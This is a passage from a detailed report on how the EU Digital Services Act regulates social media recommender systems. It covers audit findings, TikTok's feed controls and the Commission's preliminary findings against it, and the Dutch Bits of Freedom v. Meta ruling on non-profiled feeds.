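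Christel Schaldemose, the Danish politician who led the European Parliament's work on the law, had wanted platforms to switch personalized recommendations off unless users asked for them. According to a Euractiv article quoted in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), that idea failed and lawmakers settled for a non-profiled option. The compromise probably matters a great deal because far more people keep a feature that is on by default than switch one on themselves, as Meta found with hidden like counts. Because profiled feeds remain the default in Europe, the right to a different feed directly helps only people who find and use the switch.

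### Which services each article binds

| Article | Who has to comply | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely |
| 26 | Online platforms that show ads | Tell people, from the ad itself, the main reasons they are seeing it and how to change them; don't target ads by profiling people with sensitive data |
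| 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems | Describe the main parameters, and any options to change them, in the terms and conditions; put a switch next to the feed where several options exist |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the risks their services pose to society, then reduce them |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines with recommender systems | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system |

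The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network, app store or marketplace. Netflix generally falls outside this definition, however much it personalizes, because it picks its own catalog. Articles 25 to 27 apply to all online platforms except those run by small companies. The other articles in the table apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The Commission can fine the companies that run these services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

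The DSA's introductory text gives examples of the designs that Article 25 targets, such as making one choice more prominent than another or repeatedly asking people for a decision they have already made. But the article doesn't cover practices that already fall under EU data protection law or consumer law on unfair commercial practices. It is therefore debatable whether Article 25 covers a design that steers people toward profiling, since profiling is mainly a data protection matter.

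The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, addressed the overlap between the DSA and the GDPR in September 2026. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present feed options equally, avoid nudging users toward the profiled one and honor their choice. They also advise platforms to stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while a user has the non-profiled option on. Otherwise a platform could keep building a profile of someone using a chronological feed and apply it if they switched back.

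Articles 34 and 35, by contrast, don't depend on what users do. Very large services have to examine how their design, including their recommender systems, might spread illegal content or harm elections, children, mental health or fundamental rights. They then have to take reasonable measures against the risks they find, which can mean changing the ranking for everybody. In November 2026 the Commission relied on these two articles in a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding also matters for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

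### A description of the system, with no reason for each post

Article 27 requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language". They must at least give the criteria that matter most in choosing what people see, and the reasons for their relative importance. A video app could comply by writing in its terms that watch time, likes and followed accounts drive its recommendations, and that watch time counts most because it best predicts what people will enjoy. The article does not require the app to tell a user why it recommended a particular diet video.

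The law does require platforms to explain why a user was shown a particular ad. Someone who sees an ad for running shoes therefore has a right to learn why, but has no equivalent right for the post above it.

Putting this information in the terms and conditions drew early criticism. Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan argued in Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) that even useful information may not help people if platforms bury it there. They cited research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, in which users preferred visual, interactive and personal explanations that let them adjust the system on the spot. Terms of service can offer few of these features. Gahntz and Pershan also warned that a line like "because you liked similar content" reveals nothing meaningful about a system's parameters, so giving a reason for each post wouldn't necessarily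 be an improvement.

The DSA doesn't define "main parameters", but an older EU law on search engines and marketplaces uses the same phrase. The Commission's 2020 guidelines on that law ask companies not only to list the main parameters but also to explain the reasoning they used to identify them. They also warn that too much detail can leave readers with no meaningful information. Fabbri's doctoral thesis, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), treats these guidelines as the best available hint of what regulators expect, though the Commission has since proposed repealing the law they interpret.

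Minors may get more explanation and control than the DSA's wording gives adults. In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the Commission asks platforms to explain why they recommended each piece of content, including which signals they used. It also asks them to let minors choose what kinds of content they want more or less of, and to prioritize explicit signals such as a chosen topic or a "not interested" click. The guidelines address two common complaints about Article 27, but only for minors.

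Adults might also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board doesn't rule out that showing someone particular content could count as such a decision, especially when the consequences are serious. Few posts in a feed are likely to meet that standard.

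### The dispute over Article 27(3)

If a platform offers several ranking options, Article 27(3) requires it to provide a function that lets users select and change their preferred option at any time. This function must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears.

Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, describe a "minimalist" interpretation that platforms seem to follow, under which a company must make any options it has easy to reach but doesn't have to create them. A platform with a single fixed ranking would comply by describing it. Critics answer that users then get no control, although the purpose of the rules, according to the DSA's Recital 70, is to ensure that people can influence how platforms present information to them.

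The wording of Article 27(1) favors the platforms, because "any options" suggests there may be none. Article 38 requires only very large platforms and search engines to create an option, and lawmakers would hardly have needed it in that form if Article 27 already required one from every platform. Even *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), a study that argues for stronger user rights, accepts that Article 27 doesn't require options to exist. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article lacks.

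Fabbri offers a better argument for companies that have signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, among them Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. One of the code's commitments is to give users options for recommender systems, and the Commission treats the code as a benchmark for judging whether signatories comply with the DSA on disinformation. Fabbri concludes that signatories must offer controls beyond a switch to turn off profiling. But the code is voluntary, and the benchmark covers only the risks of disinformation, so a signatory could still dispute how far the code extends the law.

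Article 38 guarantees users of very large platforms a feed that isn't based on profiling. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) argues that because Article 38 applies "in addition to" Article 27, the switch to that feed must also be directly accessible. The remaining dispute about these platforms is whether users should get anything between full profiling and none. On smaller platforms, the minimalist reading can leave users with no choice.

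Other controls are technically possible. Reviglio and Fabbri describe Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, which operates under a law requiring platforms to let people select or remove the tags that describe their interests. Douyin divides "food delicacies" into subcategories such as traditional snacks and buying ingredients, and users can set how much weight each gets. They suggest a simpler control for Europe, in which users would choose what percentage of their feed is personalized. Neither Douyin's tags nor the proposed percentage comes with evidence that the ranking changes to match users' choices, so both would need the kind of test researchers ran on YouTube's buttons.

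By early 2026 the Commission still had not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), and companies and their auditors had been interpreting it themselves. The article does not say whether a user's choice must last after they close the app, so a Dutch court had to decide.

### What the auditors checked

Article 37 requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. The first round covered August 2023 to June 2024. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four of the reports, about 180 pages in all. They coded what each auditor said it had done and separated claims the auditor had tested from those based on the platform's own statements. The table shows what the auditors concluded about the two articles on recommender systems, and whether and how they checked that users' settings worked.

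| Service | Auditor | Result | How the auditor checked the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Passed Articles 27 and 38 | Inspected recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Instagram | EY | Passed Articles 27 and 38 | Confirmed that the function existed and was easy to reach |
| Facebook | EY | Passed Articles 27 and 38 | Followed nearly the same procedure as for Instagram |
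| TikTok | KPMG | Failed Articles 27(1), 27(3) and 38 | Couldn't confirm that the options had worked throughout the period |

Only the YouTube report describes a test of effectiveness, and it gives no numbers. An auditor who sees some videos change after pressing a button can report that the option influences the system, but that finding would be consistent with both independent results for "Not interested", 11% and 88%.

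KPMG said it lacked the evidence to assess every change TikTok made to its systems during the year. The same problem probably affected the other audits, since all of these platforms change their rankings constantly. Solarova and colleagues noticed that the auditor who admitted this limit gave a negative conclusion, while auditors who made claims without supporting statistics gave positive ones. However, the researchers saw only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more detail.

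The companies also helped to write the standards by which auditors judged them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how six platforms and their auditors interpreted the same phrases. For Snap, "easily accessible" meant "available to all users", which would include a setting five menus deep. Pinterest's definition described a pop-up on the home page, followed by a permanent place in the settings. Facebook's called for "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points". The public version of TikTok's report blacks out the definition, and the reports for YouTube and X include no definitions for these articles.

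TikTok defined an "option" unusually strictly, as a tool that changes the main parameters beyond ordinary use of the app. Keyword filters didn't count because they only remove videos from the pool, and general settings and the non-personalized feed didn't count either. Fabbri presents this as KPMG's interpretation, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists it among the definitions TikTok gave its auditor. TikTok therefore seems to have set itself a higher standard than its competitors did and failed to meet it.

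This creates a bad incentive, because a company that wants to pass next year could supply a vaguer definition. Other legal scholars whom Fabbri cites worry that platforms will also choose auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet. But TikTok's failure may be weaker evidence about its app than it seems. KPMG criticized the design of the company's "controls", which auditors usually use to mean internal compliance checks, so part of the problem may have been TikTok's procedures rather than the options it gave users. It failed on Article 38 only because Stories lacked a non-personalized option for part of the year.

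X's auditor had planned to test the platform's systems directly but reduced the testing because the necessary experts weren't available.

Auditors had similar trouble with Article 26's ban on targeting ads by sensitive traits such as health or political opinions. For YouTube, they checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list of targeting criteria, and for TikTok, that the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords. Solarova and colleagues object that neither check can show whether a platform reaches people with these traits through patterns in their behavior. Panoptykon's 2021 study of one Facebook user's ads pointed to the same gap.

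Solarova and colleagues propose adding sock-puppet audits to the yearly checks. These would measure efficacy and persistence, which the current audits mostly leave out. They wouldn't show whether real users can find a setting, so auditors would still need usability tests.

### Hundreds of signals, a few dozen controls

Fabbri checked the same kind of compliance from a user's side. He read the audit reports, the companies' responses and their risk assessments for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, then went through each mobile app to see whether the controls matched the documents. He published the results with the computer scientist Ludovico Boratto in 2025 as *Auditing Recommender Systems for User Empowerment*, which became a chapter of the thesis.

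Instagram's documents list 442 signals and 55 user controls across ten recommender systems, including the main feed, Stories and search. TikTok's documents list 170 signals and 22 controls. Both companies disclose about eight signals for every control. The ratio is only a rough measure, since the same signal may appear on the lists for several systems and one powerful control could matter more than 50 weak ones.

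Fabbri's more serious criticism is that most of Instagram's controls were ordinary actions such as unfollowing, muting, hiding or reporting. The few that let people adjust how much they saw of a type of content, such as choosing "more", "standard" or "less" for sensitive posts, applied only to posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Instagram didn't explain how much difference these settings made. In late 2025, after the review, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", a topic list that partly provides the controls Fabbri found missing.

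He also found problems that the auditors had not raised. Instagram's descriptions listed many signals without explaining how much each one counted. If "relative importance" in Article 27 means weight, Instagram was in breach, although EY had judged it compliant. Instagram's documentation also left out the app's control for the amount of political content.

Google says YouTube uses more than 80 billion parameters, which it sorts into 12 groups, each with a matching control. But when Fabbri reviewed YouTube, it had no single switch to turn profiling off. Users had to delete or pause their watch history, search history and other Google activity. EY accepted these settings as compliance with Article 38.

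EDRi disagrees, and complained to Belgium's telecommunications regulator in March 2026 after examining YouTube's website and apps the month before. According to the complaint, people can get the non-profiled version only by switching off their YouTube history, which means losing the list of videos they have watched. The screens for creating an account don't mention the non-profiled option, and include a warning that turning history off will make recommendations worse in other Google products. EDRi wants a directly accessible choice that doesn't require people to give up an unrelated feature.

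The complaint comes from an advocacy group arguing a case and covers a later period than EY's audit. But its factual claims are easy to check and fit Fabbri's account. If both are right, EY passed a setting that many users wouldn't recognize as a choice of feed.

It is also hard to tell whether a non-profiled option works without profiling. An auditor can confirm that an alternative feed exists, but may not be able to show that the platform has stopped predicting people's tastes by other means. What counts as profiling is also unclear. For example, KPMG noted that TikTok's alternative uses location, and a feed of videos popular near the user draws on personal data without necessarily predicting anything about that person.

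### How many people would switch

No platform appears to have published the share of its EU users who choose the non-profiled option. The DSA doesn't require platforms to disclose this figure, since its mandatory transparency reports mostly cover content moderation. This is a serious omission, because without the figure nobody can tell whether Article 38 has changed what many Europeans see.

The closest evidence is a survey about intentions. *Contesting personalized recommender systems*, published in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, reports the answers of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They answered in October and November 2022, before the DSA's rules applied. The researchers asked which kind of social media feed they would prefer if they had the choice:

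- 37.8% chose recommendations based on what they had watched or read before.
- 18.1% chose recommendations based on the choices of similar users.
- 19.4% chose content in random order, without personalization.
- 24.7% didn't know.

About one person in five would opt out, or one in four of those who had a preference. The share varied little by platform, from 16.1% for the short-video app Kwai to 20.9% for Facebook. Germans were the most likely to opt out and Brazilians the least.

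People's odds of choosing the random feed fell by 57% for each extra point of approval of automated recommendations on a five-point scale. The odds rose by 17% for each point of awareness of how platforms use algorithms and by 20% for each point of worry about privacy. Believing that social media harms health or democracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. The researchers suggest that platforms should regularly remind users how recommendations work, since more aware people were more likely to want an alternative. But the survey measured awareness and preference at the same time, so it can't show that teaching people about algorithms would lead them to opt out.

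The 19.4% is a poor forecast of how many people will use the non-profiling option that Article 38 requires. Random order is unattractive, and a feed of recent posts from friends would probably have drawn more people. But choosing a survey answer takes little effort, and nobody had to give up a feed they were used to. Germany was also the only EU country in the sample.

In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of the American X users were already using the chronological feed, an easily reached tab, but only 0.72% of Facebook users hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on themselves. Uptake of a non-profiled feed could plausibly fall anywhere between these figures, depending on where the platform puts the switch, which is why much of the legal argument concerns a phrase like "directly and easily accessible".

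### The case for the rules if few people use them

The rules could be worthwhile even if only 1% of users ever chose a feed not based on profiling, because regulators, researchers and journalists can use them on everyone's behalf. Gahntz and Pershan argued in 2023 that the articles on users belong with the DSA's provisions on audits, risk assessments and researchers' access to data, and that none would be enough alone.

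A published description gives outsiders something to check. Fabbri could spot the missing political-content control only because Instagram had published a list of its controls. Benzaamia and colleagues could compare the explanations people saw with the ad archives because the DSA requires both. These comparisons revealed errors that an ordinary user would have had no reason to look for.

The non-profiled option is also useful for research. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues depended on X offering two feeds, and Article 38 gives researchers in the EU a similar pair for every very large platform's recommender systems. They can compare what the two versions show, even if hardly anyone normally uses the non-profiled one.

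A complaint or lawsuit brought by a few people can benefit many users. EDRi needed only a few people to document YouTube's settings for its complaint. The regulator has not yet decided, but if it agrees with EDRi, everyone who uses YouTube in the EU could get a better switch for their recommendations.

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites an objection from the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who doubt that policies aimed at individual choices can solve systemic problems. The DSA is open to this criticism where it relies on users' choices, as in Articles 27 and 38. Articles 34 and 35 partly answer it, since the Commission can demand a change in the default feed without waiting for users to act. But regulators might also accept a rarely used switch as evidence that a company has reduced a risk. Requiring companies to report how many people use the switch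 would make that harder.

The current disclosures also give experts little detail. Gahntz and Pershan wanted platforms to publish separate information for specialists, including the data a system uses and the measures it is designed to maximize. They pointed to ZDF, a German public broadcaster that has published formal definitions of such measures for its streaming service. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has called for platforms to disclose input data and weights. Li and Gao's test of X's ranking relied on weights the company had published. Instagram doesn't publish the weights of its 442 signals, so nobody can run the same test on them.

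Companies can reasonably object that spammers would also read any documents they publish. EU law on search rankings accepts this argument and doesn't require search engines to disclose information that would let people manipulate results. Article 40 of the DSA avoids this problem by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms without requiring the platforms to publish it. Researchers could ask how many people have switched to a feed that isn't based on profiling and how long they stayed on it.

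## TikTok's explanations and feed tools under investigation

In the first round of DSA audits, KPMG failed TikTok partly because it couldn't confirm that the app's feed options had worked throughout the year. Better evidence comes from researchers' tests with artificial accounts, internal documents in American lawsuits, and a European Commission investigation that produced three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026.

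### What TikTok offers its users

TikTok's main screen is the "For You" feed, an endless stream of recommended videos. Users can open the Share menu on a video and tap "Why this video" to see an explanation. TikTok said the tool was meant to help people understand individual recommendations, according to the announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. According to Social Media Today, the tool lists a couple of possible reasons, with a note that the real ones "may include" them, the same sort of hedge Facebook uses for its ads.

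Users can try to change the feed or limit their time on it with several tools:

- "Not interested" rejects a video. It is in the Share menu too, and also appears when the user holds a finger on the video.
- Keyword filters hold back videos with words or hashtags the user has chosen.
- "Manage Topics" lets people ask for more or less of a broad subject.
- A feed refresh restarts the recommendations, much as if the user had just joined.
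- Screen-time tools include a daily limit reminder, break reminders and sleep reminders.

TikTok also runs "dispersion" models, which users don't control. They are supposed to break up runs of similar videos on themes such as extreme dieting or sadness. TikTok's rules allow these videos, but seeing many of them may be harmful.

### Checking the stated reasons

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested TikTok's explanations with sock-puppet accounts, so they knew which accounts had liked, commented or followed. They collected the explanations TikTok attached to recommended videos and compared the stated reasons with the accounts' behavior and with data about the videos.

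Many of the reasons contradicted what the accounts had done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", always appeared.

The false reason is worse in one respect than Facebook's uninformative ones because it seems to show viewers how to change their feeds. A viewer who believed "You commented on similar videos" might comment less and find that the feed stayed the same.

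The 34% is the rate of one false reason for one account, so it doesn't measure how often TikTok's explanations are wrong overall. The method also can't confirm that a reason is true. If an account has liked cooking videos and TikTok says "You liked similar videos", the reason fits the account's history, but the model may have picked the video for a different reason. The number of incompatible reasons is therefore a minimum for the number of false ones.

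*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that audits of the platform become outdated quickly, and TikTok may have corrected its explanation panel since 2024. Repeating the test would be fairly easy, since it requires only an account that never comments.

### Pressing "Not interested" in the app

Most earlier audits of TikTok used its website, although about two thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues tested "Not interested" in the mobile app on simulated Android phones. They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that several accounts could start with the same history and then behave differently.

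The test covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an account watched 25 videos from a search and then went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting videos each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness videos reached 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking, 1.5% about fitness and 1.5% about betting.

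In a first trial on cooking, the team compared copies of one such account over the next 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that began skipping them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not interested" on each one. Pressing the button cut cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch them, to about the level of an account with no interest in cooking. Liu and colleagues measured a drop close to this, 88%, on YouTube's homepage with similarly persistent accounts. TikTok's button worked this well even though the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which also signaled interest.

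The team then ran the experiment five times for each topic and added a stage in which some accounts went back to watching the topic they had been avoiding. In the table, a rebound means that these accounts got significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept avoiding it.

| Topic | "Not interested" beat skipping | Rebound after skipping | Rebound after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
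| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Rebounds were less common after "Not interested", but they still happened in a third of the runs. The numbers for betting may be lower partly because an account can't go back to watching betting videos if its feed contains hardly any.

A rebound is sometimes what the user wants, as when someone rejects cooking videos in January and then enjoys them in March. But for someone trying to stop gambling, one evening of watching betting videos can override what they told the app to do. TikTok can't distinguish a change of mind from a lapse by watch time alone.

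### Why adoption is a poor measure

TikTok hasn't published comparable tests of its own tools. In its 2025 DSA risk assessment, it instead reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had "actively filtered" hashtags or keywords as of March 2025.

TikTok reported 169 million EU users in its transparency report for the first half of 2025, so about 1.55% of them had set a filter. The share is 1.65% based on the 159 million users in the previous report, which covers the second half of 2024.

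A low share of users doesn't prove that the filter has failed, because most people may have nothing they want to filter. If 3% of users wanted to avoid some subject, a filter that half of them had found would be doing fairly well. TikTok hasn't said how many people want a filter, or whether the 2.6 million includes people who filtered a single word years ago and forgot about it.

The larger gap is that nobody outside TikTok knows whether these people's feeds changed. A keyword filter can only match words attached to a video. Kaplan and colleagues decided against using hashtags to identify videos on their topics because many videos have none and creators use code words to avoid suppression. Someone who filters "diet" could therefore still get many diet videos and be counted among the 2.6 million.

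TikTok could answer the question by measuring how many diet videos people saw in the weeks before and after they filtered the word, and making the same comparison for similar people who hadn't set a filter. Isola argues more generally that TikTok measures its user tools by adoption, when the legal test is whether they are effective. For repetitive feeds, she argues, the measure should be how often and for how long people get runs of videos that do harm through repetition.

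High adoption can be just as misleading. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares TikTok's and Meta's risk assessments with documents from American lawsuits over harm to minors. One document covers TikTok's screen-time tools from January 2024 to January 2025. Between 77% and 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which TikTok switched on by default in 2023. About 1.5% had break reminders and 0.7% to 1.8% had sleep reminders, which users had to turn on themselves.

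The 77% to 91% figures mostly reflect the default and don't show that anyone closed the app when the reminder appeared. An internal study of TikTok's "Take a Break" videos found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them, and concluded that most people weren't taking a break.

Low use of the optional tools is not good evidence of low demand either. In TikTok's own research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more help managing their time (two experts give different figures), but only 37% knew such tools existed. One expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

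### A ceiling on how well the tools could work

The lawsuits also revealed a limit on how much TikTok would let its screen-time tools reduce use. According to the plaintiffs, the company's global head of research and development wrote that TikTok could accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users. A senior product manager said that leadership wanted the team to monitor whether the tools harmed "guardrail metrics", which included this limit. Another employee, commenting on the tests, worried about lost advertising revenue.

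Chapman and Steinberg calculate how the limit would affect heavy users. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the top tenth spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok. A 5% cut from 242 minutes would be about 12 minutes, leaving 230.

The limit would have mattered most for tools that TikTok switches on for everyone. Suppose the company measured the drop as an average over all users in a test, as is usual. If 1.5% of them turn on break reminders, the average falls by only about 1.5% even if they all stop using TikTok, so an optional tool with such low uptake could never reach the limit. A default reminder that 80% of users have would reach it after cutting their time by about 6%. The rule could therefore have discouraged TikTok from shipping the tools most likely to help people who don't look for settings.

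It isn't clear how strictly TikTok applied the limit. One expert for the plaintiffs reports that tests of the tools found an effect on minors of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. In TikTok's data, people it believed to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, or about 104 minutes, so a cut of 10 minutes would be nearly 10%. The tests may have covered heavier users, or TikTok may have let some tools exceed the limit. Chapman and Steinberg describe the 5% as an initial requirement, so the company may have relaxed it later.

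Most of this evidence comes from the plaintiffs' filings and from experts they hired, who had reason to choose the most damaging passages. The defendants point out that they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present their evidence and interpretation. Many of the figures are undated, some cover only American users, and some documents are older than TikTok's newer tools. The adoption figures are probably more reliable than the claims about motive, because a table of adoption rates is harder to take out of context than a sentence from a chat. Chapman and Steinberg note that the documents have so far revealed little about the recommender system itself.

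### The Commission's findings

The European Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and published its first preliminary findings on the app's design two years later. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. It argues that together these features can put people into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. It also says TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night.

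In the Commission's preliminary view, the time-management tools that TikTok offered as a remedy don't seem to help people reduce their use, because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. It doubts that parental controls work well either, since parents need time and skill to set them up. This fits the internal study of the "Take a Break" videos.

TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*.

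In July the European Commission added preliminary findings on minors' accounts. It wants videos from minors' "public" accounts to be visible by default only to TikTok users the minor has accepted, and wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users.

The preliminary findings of November 6, 2026 cover only the recommender system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to the press release, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest. The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough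 to reduce it.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials told reporters they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips. Any one of these can be harmless, but the officials were concerned about what happens when someone sees hundreds of them. They said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that "Not interested" stops working after a while, and that the dispersion models are ineffective.

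Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing before a decision, according to a press release reprinted by IT-Online. All three sets of findings were still preliminary on November 9, 2026, when Isola published her analysis.

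Outsiders can't yet check the Commission's claim about "Not interested". The Commission says it analyzed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, but it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment supports part of the claim. The button's effect sometimes disappeared, but the accounts where this happened had started watching the topic again. The Commission may be describing the same rebound, or it may have found that the effect fades even for people who keep pressing the button, which would be a more serious fault.

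*ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok served more similar videos on mainstream topics, but it found no rabbit holes of extreme content for interests in war and mental health. This result and the Commission's case can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the case doesn't depend on videos becoming more extreme. A feed of two hundred mildly sad videos would worry the Commission even if none of them were extreme.

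TikTok may already know how well its dispersion models work. Martin mentions an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. A 16-year-old in the group took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users would show how much the changes reduced repetition, but TikTok's risk assessment doesn't report such a comparison. As Isola points out, the assessment supports its rating of the remaining risk with counts of videos TikTok removed for breaking the rules, although dispersion deals with videos that don't break them.

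### From informing users to changing the feed

The Commission is using Articles 34 and 35 to press TikTok to change its feed for all users, whereas explanations and filters rely on each user to act. In February it suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. In November officials said they wanted recommendations to depend on explicit signals rather than implicit ones such as watch time.

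The case for this approach is strongest for children. According to Kentucky's lawsuit, a TikTok document said that minors lack the executive function to control their screen time. If that's right, tools that require self-control will fail the people who need them most, even if they work well when used.

The objection is that the Commission would be overruling people who like the feed as it is. Almost all TikTok users see plenty of legal videos on a favorite subject, and most are presumably unharmed. A regulator has to decide how many sad videos in a row are too many, and Isola notes that TikTok hasn't disclosed how much repetition its models allow.

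Explicit signals are also scarce, so a feed that relied on them would have very little information about most users unless TikTok asked them much more often. TikTok already asks new users to pick topics they're interested in, but they can skip the question, as Kaplan and colleagues did with their accounts. More frequent questions would give the system better information, but they might annoy people enough that they click anything to get back to the videos.

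The EU is still pursuing user controls. Isola expects that its forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give consumers effective ways to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, comes closer to regulating the ranking itself. Martin reports that it would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, a rule that officials said came directly from the TikTok investigation. The rule's effect will depend heavily on how the final text treats the word "solely". A feed that gave 99% of the weight to watch time and 1% to a child's chosen topics wouldn't rely solely on engagement, but the child would probably not notice any difference from one that did.

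## Bits of Freedom v. Meta, a lawsuit over a feed choice that did not last

The Commission wants TikTok to change its feed for everyone. A Dutch lawsuit against Meta dealt with the narrower question of how long a platform must keep a non-profiled feed on after a user chooses it.

Facebook and Instagram had offered such feeds since March 2022. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the summons that the Dutch digital rights group served on Meta, describes how users reached them. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that it led to other feeds. The iPhone app had a small "v" next to "For you". On Facebook, people had to go through a separate menu.

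Users who found the chronological feed lost it when they closed the app, because the next visit began with the profiled feed. A person who opened Instagram eight times a day would have had to select the chronological feed nearly 3,000 times a year. Instagram users also had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. Sorting comments by time worked for only one post, and the next post's comments appeared in profiled order again.

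### From complaint to summons

In April 2025, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and EDRi brought the first challenge, a complaint to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on behalf of an Irish user. Ireland shares supervision of Facebook and Instagram with the European Commission because Meta runs its European business from Dublin.

The regulator was still assessing that complaint when Bits of Freedom sent Meta demand letters in August. Talks between the lawyers failed, and the group sued on September 8. It chose summary proceedings, a fast-track procedure in which a Dutch judge gives a provisional ruling on an urgent matter. The Netherlands was due to elect a new parliament on October 29. About 9.9 million people there used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram.

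Besides a feed setting that lasted, Bits of Freedom asked the judge to make Meta put the word "Profiled" above every profiled feed, tell people about the alternative in a pop-up when they opened the app, and publish how much each ranking factor counts. It also asked for a penalty of €250,000 a day, up to €100 million. The group argued that Meta could make these changes in two weeks, since X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already had settings that lasted.

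### Why the choice has to last

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on October 2, 2025, relying mainly on the words "preferred option" in Article 27(3). According to the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, part of the Dutch economics ministry, the judge held that such a preference must by definition last until the user changes it.

Meta's apps discarded a user's choice of the non-profiled feed when the user visited another section. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, quotes the judge's reasoning that selecting this feed takes a deliberate action, and that merely moving around the app is not a deliberate choice to undo it.

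The judge also relied on Article 25, the ban on manipulative designs, or "dark patterns". According to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), the judge found it plausible that constant resets cause "choice fatigue", in which people give up on a choice because they have to keep making it, and therefore considered the reset a dark pattern. As far as the published accounts show, Bits of Freedom offered no measurements of fatigue, but the argument from Article 27(3) doesn't need any. Neither argument depends on whether chronological feeds are good for people, which the trials on Facebook and X left in doubt.

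The judge considered access separately, going through the apps screen by screen. The table is based on the summary in CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

| Screen | How users reached the non-profiled version | Easy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch on the screen itself | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the logo | No |
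| Instagram Reels | Hidden, or visible only after swiping | No |
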